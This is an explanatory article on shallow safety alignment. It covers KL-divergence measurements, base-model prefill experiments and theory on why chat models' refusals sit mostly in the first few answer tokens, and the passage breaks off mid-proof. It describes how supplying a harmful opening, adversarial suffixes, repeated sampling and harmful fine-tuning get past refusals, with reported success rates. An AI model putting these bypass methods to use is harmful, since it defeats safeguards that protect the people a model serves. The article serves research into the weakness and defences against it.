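# Shallow safety alignment: how far refusal in chat models depends on the first few tokens of the answer

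## What shallow safety alignment means

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness in how chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Safety training teaches a model to open its answer with words like "I cannot", but changes much less about what it writes later in the answer. If the answer starts without a refusal, by accident or because of an attacker, the model will often give the harmful answer roughly as it would have before safety training. The idea got its name in 2024 and connects several attacks that researchers had found separately.

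### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the user's request and the answer so far. A sampling procedure then picks one token and adds it to the answer. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. The model does not change a token once it is in the answer.

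The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per position, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, sets out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer's tokens before position $t$. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "cannot" 0.95 after "I", and "help" 0.8 after "I cannot". The opening "I cannot help" then has probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68.

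Each factor depends on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. If someone else writes the first few tokens of the answer and has the model continue, only the factors for the later tokens matter, however unlikely the model was to begin that way itself. The supplied opening is called a prefill, and using one is the simplest way to find out what a model would do if it failed to refuse at the start.

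### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a model to predict text, using enormous amounts of unlabeled text, in a stage called pre-training (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions, let alone decline them. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large Llama base model receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

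That further training usually combines two or three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses paired comparisons but, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, needs no separate scoring model. For safety, the example answers and the preferred answers to harmful requests are refusals. The result is an aligned model. None of the three methods, in its usual form, specifies how far into an answer the tendency to refuse should extend.

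### Comparing two models at one position

To find out where training has changed a model, one can give the base model and the aligned model the same request and the same partial answer, and compare their probabilities for the next token. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $i$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

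It equals zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

A real calculation runs over tens of thousands of possible tokens, but two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say the next token either leads into a refusal or leads into compliance. At the first position of the answer to a harmful request, the base model refuses with probability 0.3 and complies with probability 0.7, while the aligned model has 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence of aligned from base is

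0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.3) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.7) ≈ 1.14 nats.

Now move to a later position, with some harmful text already on the page. The base model turns to refusal with probability 0.02 and the aligned model with probability 0.05:

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.98) ≈ 0.016 nats.

By this measure, training has changed the first position about seventy times as much as the later one. The order of the two models matters, since putting the base model first would give 2.62 nats at the first position instead of 1.14. Most figures in this literature put the aligned model first.

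### The definition, and its limiting case

The invented numbers above follow the pattern that *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reported for real Llama and Gemma models. The paper named this pattern shallow safety alignment in a 2024 preprint, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2025. By the paper's definition, a model has shallow safety alignment if its training adapts the base model's probabilities primarily "over the very first few output tokens" to produce a basic refusal.

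Their limiting case shows why that is a problem. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Imagine safety training that drives the probability of $h_1$ to zero and touches nothing else, so that the remainder would still follow $h_1$ with certainty:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The model never produces $h$ on its own, so anyone who tests it by asking for $h$ and reading the reply will find it perfectly safe with respect to that answer. But anyone who can supply $h_1$ gets the rest. No actual model is this extreme, and the first factor never quite reaches zero in practice, but a large gap remains with less extreme numbers. If the first token has probability 0.01 and the remainder has probability 0.9 once the first token is in place, the model gives the harmful answer in fewer than one reply in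 a hundred on its own, and in nine out of ten when someone supplies the first token.

In deep safety alignment, by contrast, the probability of the harmful remainder $h_{>k}$ stays low after any number $k$ of harmful tokens, or at least up to some large $k$, so a model that has begun a harmful answer can still switch to refusing. Qi and colleagues introduced this counterfactual as a goal and then tried to achieve it.

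The definition sets no exact threshold for "primarily" or "first few", but in one experiment Qi and colleagues treat the first five tokens as the ones to protect, which gives an idea of the scale. Depth here means distance along the answer, not the layers of the neural network. Qi and colleagues allow that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as whether it survives later retraining. Their definition has become the usual one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) turns it into a theorem about training, in which the probabilities of early tokens change while those of late tokens stay close to the base model's. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes it as the accepted description of current models.

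KL divergence alone cannot establish that a model is deeply aligned, because it measures how far probabilities have moved but not in which direction. One also has to look at what the models write. At the later position in the example, the base model refused with probability 0.02. An aligned model that refused there with probability 0.001 would be more dangerous than the base model, yet its divergence would again be about 0.016 nats. Qi and colleagues note this limitation in their own measurements.

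### Counting harmful answers

Many of the experiments use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compiled it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their policies. It has 30 instructions in each of 11 categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm. They left out some prohibited uses, such as tailored legal or medical advice, because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests.

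Reading hundreds of answers for every model and every attack takes too long, so a second language model, in this case GPT-4, grades them. It receives the relevant policy, the instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a score from 1 (the answer declines) to 5 (the answer fully carries out the harmful request). An older and cheaper method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts answers without them as harmful. This method can count a harmful answer as a refusal when a model gives full instructions for an attack and then adds that such attacks are illegal, because the disclaimer resembles the wording of a refusal.

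Four of the paper's authors checked the judge against their own scores on 400 answers. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for the exact score and 0.79 for harmful versus harmless, with the cutoff at 3. That is respectable for a task on which people also differ. However, the published rates count only answers that score 5, so an answer that contains some prohibited content but falls short of what the user wanted is counted as safe.

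The harmfulness rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer when nobody is attacking the model. When somebody is, that share is called the attack success rate (ASR). An ASR of 50% on HEx-PHI means that 165 of the 330 instructions got a harmful answer.

Two attack success rates are not always comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that measure different things. In the shallow alignment paper, for example, the test of attacks on the sampling procedure runs each request under dozens of settings and keeps the most harmful result, while the test of supplied openings has no such selection. A higher success rate for the sampling attacks would therefore not show that they work better on any single try. Comparisons of one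 model before and after a change, using the same attack and the same judge, are more reliable.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that alignment training may be shallow predates its application to safety. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. In a comparison over 300 prompts, people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with safety, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and was more likely to respond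 unsafely when that intent was implicit.

That evidence is indirect, since it shows how little data is enough but not what the data changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared aligned and base models token by token. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding, then gave the base model the same preceding text at every position and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that did change were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they included "cannot" and "sorry". The two models also differed less later in the answer. KL divergence fell with position, and soon after the fifth token the base model ranked the aligned model's choice better than fifth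 on average.

Some of that fading is to be expected from the experiment's design. The base model was always continuing an answer that the aligned model had begun, and a good beginning makes the rest much easier to predict. So the result shows that a base model can continue a helpful answer that an aligned model has begun. Lin and colleagues did not study whether an aligned model would continue a *harmful* one.

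The broad hypothesis has drawn strong criticism. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning improves substantially with more fine-tuning examples and that models can learn new knowledge after pre-training. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert says it is wrong, citing base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning and then do better on many tests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that supporters and critics were often debating different claims because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

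Refusals could be shallow even if the critics are right about everything else. A model might learn a great deal of mathematics after pre-training and still have its refusals concentrated in the first few tokens. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence for such a split. Its experiment isolated the superficial part of what a model learned from alignment and added only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it fell short on mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that refusal is partly a separable component in some models, but denies that this makes safety as a whole a filter added at the end.

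Qi and colleagues added the focus on safety and the link to attacks. They measured the divergence along harmful answers instead of helpful ones, a case Lin and colleagues had left open. Qi and colleagues then argued that four kinds of attack exploit the same weakness: supplying the opening of the model's answer, adversarial suffixes (strings added to a request to make the model begin by agreeing), repeated sampling, and small amounts of harmful fine-tuning. They acknowledge that attackers had been using this weakness for some time before it had a name, and they do not claim that it accounts for every way of breaking a model's safety training.

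## Measuring where aligned and base models differ

Qi and colleagues based their claim on two measurements. They gave base models the opening of a refusal and counted how often a harmful answer still followed. They also compared the token probabilities of base and aligned models at each position of a harmful answer. Both measurements used Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Gemma-7B, from 2024. They chose these two model families because they considered the families' safety training the closest to that used for leading commercial models.

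### Giving a base model the start of a refusal

The two aligned models almost always begin their refusals with stock phrases. On the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These phrases are a tiny part of the answer; one Llama refusal, to a request for help breaking into a house, was 325 tokens long.

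The percentages probably overstate how uniform the models are. The sampling procedure drew only from the most probable tokens, just enough of them to reach a combined probability of 60%, so a first token with a probability of 70% would have appeared every time.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether such words alone could make a base model safe. They began the two base models' answers with each of five refusal openings, let the models write the rest, and had GPT-4 grade the results. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

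| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Neither base model was trained to refuse, yet the longest opening removed nearly all the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, where the models learned from ordinary text that someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what they have just declined to do. Shorter openings allow more continuations that aren't refusals, so "I cannot" could still lead to "I cannot recommend this enough".

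*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* supports this explanation with a more direct measurement that includes a newer model. It paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token of those texts. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5, which is high for open-ended writing, where many different words would fit. A base model is therefore about as likely to continue a refusal as a harmful answer once either has begun.

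Only answers with the top harm score count as harmful, so a base model's answer counts as safe even if it says "I cannot" and then drifts off topic, or supplies half of what the user wanted. *ShallowDefend* compared several judges and found only moderate agreement on individual answers. That disagreement could not explain the fall from 68.6% to 2.1%, but the strict cutoff could hide some partly harmful answers among those counted as safe.

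The aligned models gave no harmful answers after any of the five openings. After "I cannot", base Llama gave harmful answers in 16.4% of cases and aligned Llama in none. Safety training must therefore have changed something beyond those two words, though perhaps only the next one or two, since adding "fulfill" lowered the base model's rate to 5.4%. In the 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues wrote that the opening "I cannot fulfill" makes a base model "as safe as aligned models". The difference between 5.4% and zero does not quite support that claim, and they left the sentence out of the published version.

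The experiment shows that a developer could make a base model look safe by raising the probability of only a few opening words, but real safety training may not work this way. It might instead have made harmful text improbable at every position, and the resulting model would also begin its refusals with "I cannot". Ordinary testing could not tell the two models apart, because neither would reach the part of a harmful answer where they differ. To see the difference, a tester has to start each model in the middle of a harmful answer and look at what it would write next.

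### Divergence along a harmful answer

Measuring this difference requires harmful answers, which aligned models seldom write. Qi and colleagues got them from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning in earlier work. It answered all 330 HEx-PHI instructions, and they called the resulting pairs of instructions and answers Harmful HEx-PHI.

For an instruction $x$ with harmful answer $y$, they then computed the KL divergence at each position $k$:

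$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Both models receive the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of GPT-3.5's answer, and neither generates any text. At $k = 1$ the input includes none of the harmful answer, so the comparison is between how the two models would begin. At $k = 6$ the input includes the first five tokens of the harmful answer, and the comparison is between the models' predictions for the sixth.

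In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Training greatly changed how the model begins an answer, but once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model's next-token probabilities are close to the base model's, and a base model tends to continue it. Qi and colleagues concluded that current aligned models are "likely exploiting this shortcut".

They also describe the result as a matter of spending: most of the KL "budget" for safety goes to the first few tokens. This is a loose way of speaking. The total divergence between two models' answers to a request does break down into one term per position, but the terms are averages over answers that the aligned model writes itself:

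$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{aligned}}} \sum_{k} D_k$$

An aligned model almost never writes the answers in Harmful HEx-PHI, so they contribute almost nothing to this total. The measured profile shows how the two models differ when someone else has created the situation, for example when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer. That is the right situation for studying attacks, but the profile is not a breakdown of the total.

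Using another model's answers ensures that every model in the comparison reads exactly the same text, but those answers are in GPT-3.5's style. If Llama could be made to write its own harmful answer, it might add warnings along the way, and the aligned and base models might differ more at those points. The published profile cannot rule this out.

A falling curve is also weak evidence by itself. Lin and colleagues found that divergence fell along helpful answers too, where later tokens were easier to predict. Qi and colleagues did not plot harmless answers next to the harmful ones.

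The stronger evidence is that the aligned model diverges so little from the base model in the middle of a harmful answer, where a deeply aligned model should be likely to stop and the base model would continue. The two models don't have to agree there just because the text is predictable. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, its divergence from the base model rose at the later positions.

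### One newer model

Few researchers have repeated the measurement on newer models. In the closest replication, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI. The divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 at late token positions.

The shape is the same, but the tail is more than a quarter of the starting value, which is not negligible. At those values, the divergence over the first five tokens adds up to 9, and the next 18 tokens add another 9. Over a full-length answer, most of the total divergence would come after the opening.

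A tail of 0.5 also leaves plenty of room for safe behaviour. Suppose that at some late position the base model would turn to a refusal with probability 0.02 and the aligned model with probability 0.27, and that they agree on everything else. The divergence is then

0.27 × ln(0.27 / 0.02) + 0.73 × ln(0.73 / 0.98) ≈ 0.49.

In the same study, the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 90.1% of requests when someone supplied a harmful opening. A model with a 27% chance of stopping at every token would have deep safety alignment, because it would produce twenty harmful tokens only about twice in a thousand attempts. Most of the divergence in the tail must therefore come from something other than refusal.

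Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does are mostly punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and that few are harmful in themselves. They interpret these tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete. That reading goes too far, because each model's probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must favour some tokens more. The finding does suggest that much of the difference late in the answer is stylistic.

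The paper pairs the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, the preceding release, when it describes its analysis of these tokens. If the divergence figures come from the same pair, some of the gap reflects the change of release rather than alignment.

Other recent work has plotted divergence by position, but not between an aligned model and its pre-trained base. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) followed 500 answers over 512 positions and compared models with a copy of Qwen3-0.6B that had a safety-related text in its prompt. Qwen3-0.6B had written the answers itself, which avoids the problem of borrowed answers. The original comparison needs the full token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base. Developers of closed commercial models do not normally release these, so the profile is unknown to outsiders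 for the strongest current models.

### Safety and style in one number

A chat model differs from its base model in much more than refusing. It also answers the user instead of continuing their text, greets people, makes lists and stops when it is done. These differences add to the KL divergence between the two models, and many of them appear at the start of an answer, where the safety effect should also appear. The height of the initial peak in KL divergence therefore overstates the effect of safety training.

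Several results suggest that the overstatement is large. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured the divergence between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version on different kinds of prompts, without separating token positions. The divergence was 23.38 on benign prompts and 18.93 on adversarial ones, so the models differed more on prompts with nothing to refuse. Bach and colleagues counted the tokens that the base model favoured at each position. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 at the first three positions to 35 from position 15 on, and in harmless contexts it fell from 30 to 25. The counts were higher in harmful contexts, which fits an effect of safety training, but they fell by roughly a fifth in both.

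*EOPSA* (2026) tried to separate the two components in a form of safety training where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Safety tokens, which mark a change of course, an intention or a risk, made up 29.0% of the places where student and teacher diverged, but 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest was mostly stylistic. On average, a safety token carried more than twice as much divergence as a stylistic one, but style still accounted for about half of the total. The split may be different for a base model and its chat version.

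In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a penalty kept a model close to its original probabilities during further fine-tuning. The penalty protected refusals better when it applied only to a selected set of safety tokens than when it applied to the whole vocabulary. A good part of what KL divergence measures therefore seems irrelevant to whether the model refuses.

A cleaner test would compare an aligned model with one that had the same conversational training but no refusal training. Qi and colleagues come closest to this when they measure a chat model during harmful fine-tuning, which removes its refusals. This fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, so the early peak is unlikely to come only from chat style.

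### From location to cause

KL divergence shows where two models differ, but a difference at some position may not be what makes the model refuse. Testing that requires changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Starting a base model's answer with a refusal opening is such a test, and it mostly eliminates harmful answers. The two original measurements are more convincing together because prefilling shows that the opening can determine the rest of the answer, and KL divergence shows that training changed the opening most.

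*ShallowDefend* moves the point at which the model commits to complying or refusing. Its models first assess what the user wants, then write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The experiment compared one such model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same instructions both times. The divergence between the two versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, and forcing a decision to refuse gave a safe reply in every case, even before reinforcement learning.

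The starting point was an ordinary chat model, so this doesn't directly show how pre-trained models become aligned. But it suggests that the peak falls on whichever tokens determine how the answer goes, which in a normal chat reply are the first few.

Some kinds of training also produce high divergence late in the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think about safety before they answer, reports high divergence from the starting model throughout the response on safety data and low divergence on general data. Including general data improves on the original measurement because it shows that the training did not change the model's responses across the board. However, high divergence late in the response does not by itself show that the changes were safe.

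### How much the last layer can explain

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (NAACL 2025) examined how much of alignment a very limited change to a base model could reproduce.

In the last step of its computation, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers froze everything that produces $h$ in the base model and trained only an addition to the matrix:

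$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They adjusted $\Delta W$ to minimize the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the aligned model's. The modified model can prefer different words in a given state, but it processes the text exactly as the base model did. They call what this change can capture "superficial knowledge", where "superficial" refers to the network's layers, not to positions in the answer.

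The change was enough to make the base models refuse most harmful requests. On direct requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to zero for Llama-2-7B, matching the chat model, and from 80% to zero for the 13B version. It also fell from 29% to zero for a small Qwen model and from 92% to 12% for Mistral, whose aligned version gave harmful answers to 6%. The change helped less on mathematics problems, where Llama-2-7B went from 3.7% correct to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

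The researchers also trained a linear map on the base model's highest token scores, which models in the same family have in common, instead of on $h$. A map learned from Llama-2-7B worked even on the larger 13B base model, where it also reduced harmful answers from 80% to zero.

Across 100 test samples in the study, the base and aligned models differed most in about the first ten tokens. The new last layer brought the divergence there close to zero but removed less of it at later positions. The changes training made at the start were simple enough for one linear layer to imitate, while the later changes depended more on the layers below.

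Refusal still involves more than tone. A single linear layer can refuse harmful requests and still work through mathematics problems only if $h$ already distinguishes the two, so the base model must have learned something about the difference in pre-training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which teach the general format of a good answer, did not make it safer. It gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests, more than the base model did.

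The safety result is still weaker than a fall to zero suggests. The researchers trained on 421 AdvBench questions and tested on 100 others from the same collection, so the test requests closely resembled the training requests. The last layer also has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, which gives it ample capacity to learn a narrow task.

Above all, the test was easy. Lin and colleagues' prompting method, which shows a base model a few example exchanges without training it, already reduced harmful answers to 7%. If a few examples can do that, direct requests cannot show whether the chat model has learned anything deeper about safety that the new layer missed. Starting both models' answers with harmful openings might have shown this, but the study did not test it.

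## Why training changes mainly the first tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training does not specify how deep into an answer refusal should extend. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people do not naturally write an answer that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses to continue. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow one.

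On this view, the model can do well in every situation that comes up in training and still learn nothing about other situations, because it has no experience of them. Later papers have tried to make this argument precise, and they identify different causes.

### How much each token decides

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from a simplified version of the RLHF objective. Training looks for the model $P$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

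$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

$\text{Harm}(y)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for a complete answer, which could come from a reward model or a human judge. $\lambda$ sets the weight of avoiding harm relative to staying close to the base model. The average is over the model's own answers.

To see which tokens matter, Young follows the expected harm as the answer grows:

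$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

$h_t$ is the average score the model would get if it continued many times from the first $t$ tokens. So $h_0$ is the average over all answers, and $h_T$ is the score of the finished answer. Each token changes this average by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. These changes average zero because $h_{t-1}$ is already an average over every token that might come next.

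The harm information at position $t$ is the variance of that change, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final score:

$$\text{Var}(\text{Harm}) = \sum_{t} I_t$$

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a request start by complying, and that a fifth of those switch to refusing at the second token. Answers that refuse at either token have a harm score of 0, and the rest have a score of 1. Expected harm before the first token is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It falls to 0 if the first token starts a refusal and rises to 0.8 if it starts a compliant answer. Either way it changes by 0.4, so $I_1$ = 0.4² = 0.16.

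At token two, expected harm doesn't change for the answers that refused. For the compliant ones, it rises from 0.8 to 1 in four cases out of five and falls to 0 in the fifth, so the average squared change is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Only half of the answers are compliant, so $I_2$ = 0.08. The sum of $I_1$ and $I_2$ is 0.24, which is the variance of a score that equals 1 with probability 0.4.

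If the same model opens with compliance only 1% of the time, harm information falls to about 0.0063 at token one and 0.0016 at token two. The drop at token two is 98%. But after a compliant opening, the model still gives the harmful answer four times out of five, exactly as often as before.

### From harm information to the gradient

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the objective would change if that weight changed slightly, and a step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position:

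$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the direction in which moving the weights makes token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance can be large if the choice of token strongly affects expected harm, and is zero if every possible token leads to the same expected harm.

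The proof starts from a standard formula for the gradient, in which the harm of the whole answer is multiplied by the sum of these directions over all tokens. Young then writes the harm as its average plus the changes $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ and looks at what each contributes at position $t$. Changes from earlier tokens don't depend on $y_t$, and changes from later tokens average zero whatever $y_t$ is, so only $\Delta_t$ remains.

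Suppose training can adjust only two quantities in the example, the log-odds of complying at token one and the log-odds of turning back at token two. When the probability of complying at token one is 50%, the gradient is 0.2 for the first quantity and 0.08 for the second. When that probability is 1%, the gradients are 0.0079 and 0.0016. More generally, the size of the gradient term at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, provided the sensitivity of the token probabilities to the weights is bounded.

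Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine $\text{Harm}(y)$. At every position beyond it, harm information is zero, and so is the gradient of expected harm. So if the opening determines whether the answer will be harmful, only the opening receives a training signal about harm.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already found a related effect for whole answers. The expected gradient for a request is close to zero when the model's answers to it all get similar rewards. This also holds for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not solve the problem, because they rescale it for a whole batch of requests, and the requests with varied rewards still dominate the batch's gradient.

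That paper discusses a problem with requests to which nearly all of a model's answers are equally bad. A model that already refuses has the opposite problem, since nearly all its answers are equally good. In the example, the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.49 to 0.09. Training also depends on sampling the rare cases. If 1% of answers open with compliance, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and about two of those turn back.

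### Late changes without a safety purpose

In the same framework, if $\lambda$ is small, the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$ at the minimum of the objective. The trained model therefore stays close to the base model at positions where the token does little to determine whether the answer is harmful, which would produce the falling curve that Qi and colleagues measured.

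This version of the result assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so a change meant for the first token can also alter the fiftieth. In an appendix, Young shows that with shared weights, divergence beyond the harm horizon can be above zero, but it has no covariance with expected harm.

Young proposes measuring both the late divergence and the probability that the model returns to refusing after harmful text. The expected result is a positive divergence with a refusal probability close to the base model's. The results of Bach and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B suggest this pattern, since the model still differed from its base late in the answer but usually gave a harmful answer when given a harmful opening to continue. A proper test would also need the base model's refusal probability at the same positions.

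Beyond the horizon, expected harm no longer varies, so its covariance with anything is zero. This does not prove that training changes mainly the first tokens. Because all positions share weights, training that makes "I cannot" more likely at position one might also make it more likely at position fifty, and the theorem would still hold. Experiments are needed to measure how far refusals spread this way.

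### Is a shallow model optimal?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to standard objectives when harm has a short horizon, meaning that the first few tokens determine whether the answer is harmful, so better optimisation or more data would not deepen it. But a short opening can't fully determine harm in a real model. Language models give every token some probability, however small, so a strict horizon exists only where no continuation could make the answer harmless. An answer that begins "Sure, here is" can still continue in almost any way.

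When harm is still open, the optimum looks quite different. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the objective would have a known exact solution, which is also the starting point for deriving DPO:

$$P^*(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$$

Suppose a base model behaves as in the first example: it refuses at once in 50% of its answers, starts to comply but turns back in 10%, and gives the harmful answer in 40%. Setting $\lambda = 4.6$ makes each harmful answer 100 times less likely relative to the others. After rescaling, the optimal model refuses at once in 82.8% of its answers, turns back in 16.6%, and gives the harmful answer in 0.7%.

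After a compliant opening, the optimal model switches to refusing 96% of the time, compared with 20% for the base model. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.23 nats at the first token and, after a compliant opening, 1.39 nats at the second. Measured along a harmful answer, the optimal model's safety alignment would look deep.

It doesn't matter how rare the compliant openings are, because rarity reduces the weight of the harm that follows them and the penalty for departing from the base model there by the same factor. This is compatible with Young's bound on KL divergence, which averages over the model's own answers and so gives little weight to rare openings. The bound therefore does not directly explain the curve that Qi and colleagues measured along harmful answers.

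Rarity does affect how training gets to the optimum, and Young acknowledges that the result describes the end point and not the path. Consider gradient descent on expected harm in the two-token example, ignoring the KL penalty, and stop when compliant openings have fallen from 50% to 1%. The outcome depends heavily on how often the base model turns back after a compliant opening:

| Chance of turning back after a compliant opening | First base model | Second base model |
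|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% |
| After gradient descent, with compliant openings at 1% | 67% | 2.2% |
| At the exact optimum with λ = 4.6 | 96% | 67% |

The second model ends up shallow only because of the path training takes. Its gradient at token two is small from the start and shrinks further as compliant openings become rare. Training would have to push the probability of a compliant opening below 10⁻²² before the model's chance of turning back reached one half. The numbers would differ in a real network with shared weights, but the example suggests that training leaves a model shallow when its base model rarely abandons an answer it has begun.

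### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* studies this tendency. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, after some position $t_c$, it gives every next token in those texts a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. The paper assumes this for both refusals and harmful answers, so a base model that has begun either one continues it with near certainty.

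The argument then turns on the softmax, the function that converts a model's scores for the tokens into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly matter. With only two possible tokens, the rate at which a token's probability responds to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p$ = 0.5 and 0.0099 at $p$ = 0.99. For a full vocabulary, the paper collects all such rates in a matrix $A$ and proves

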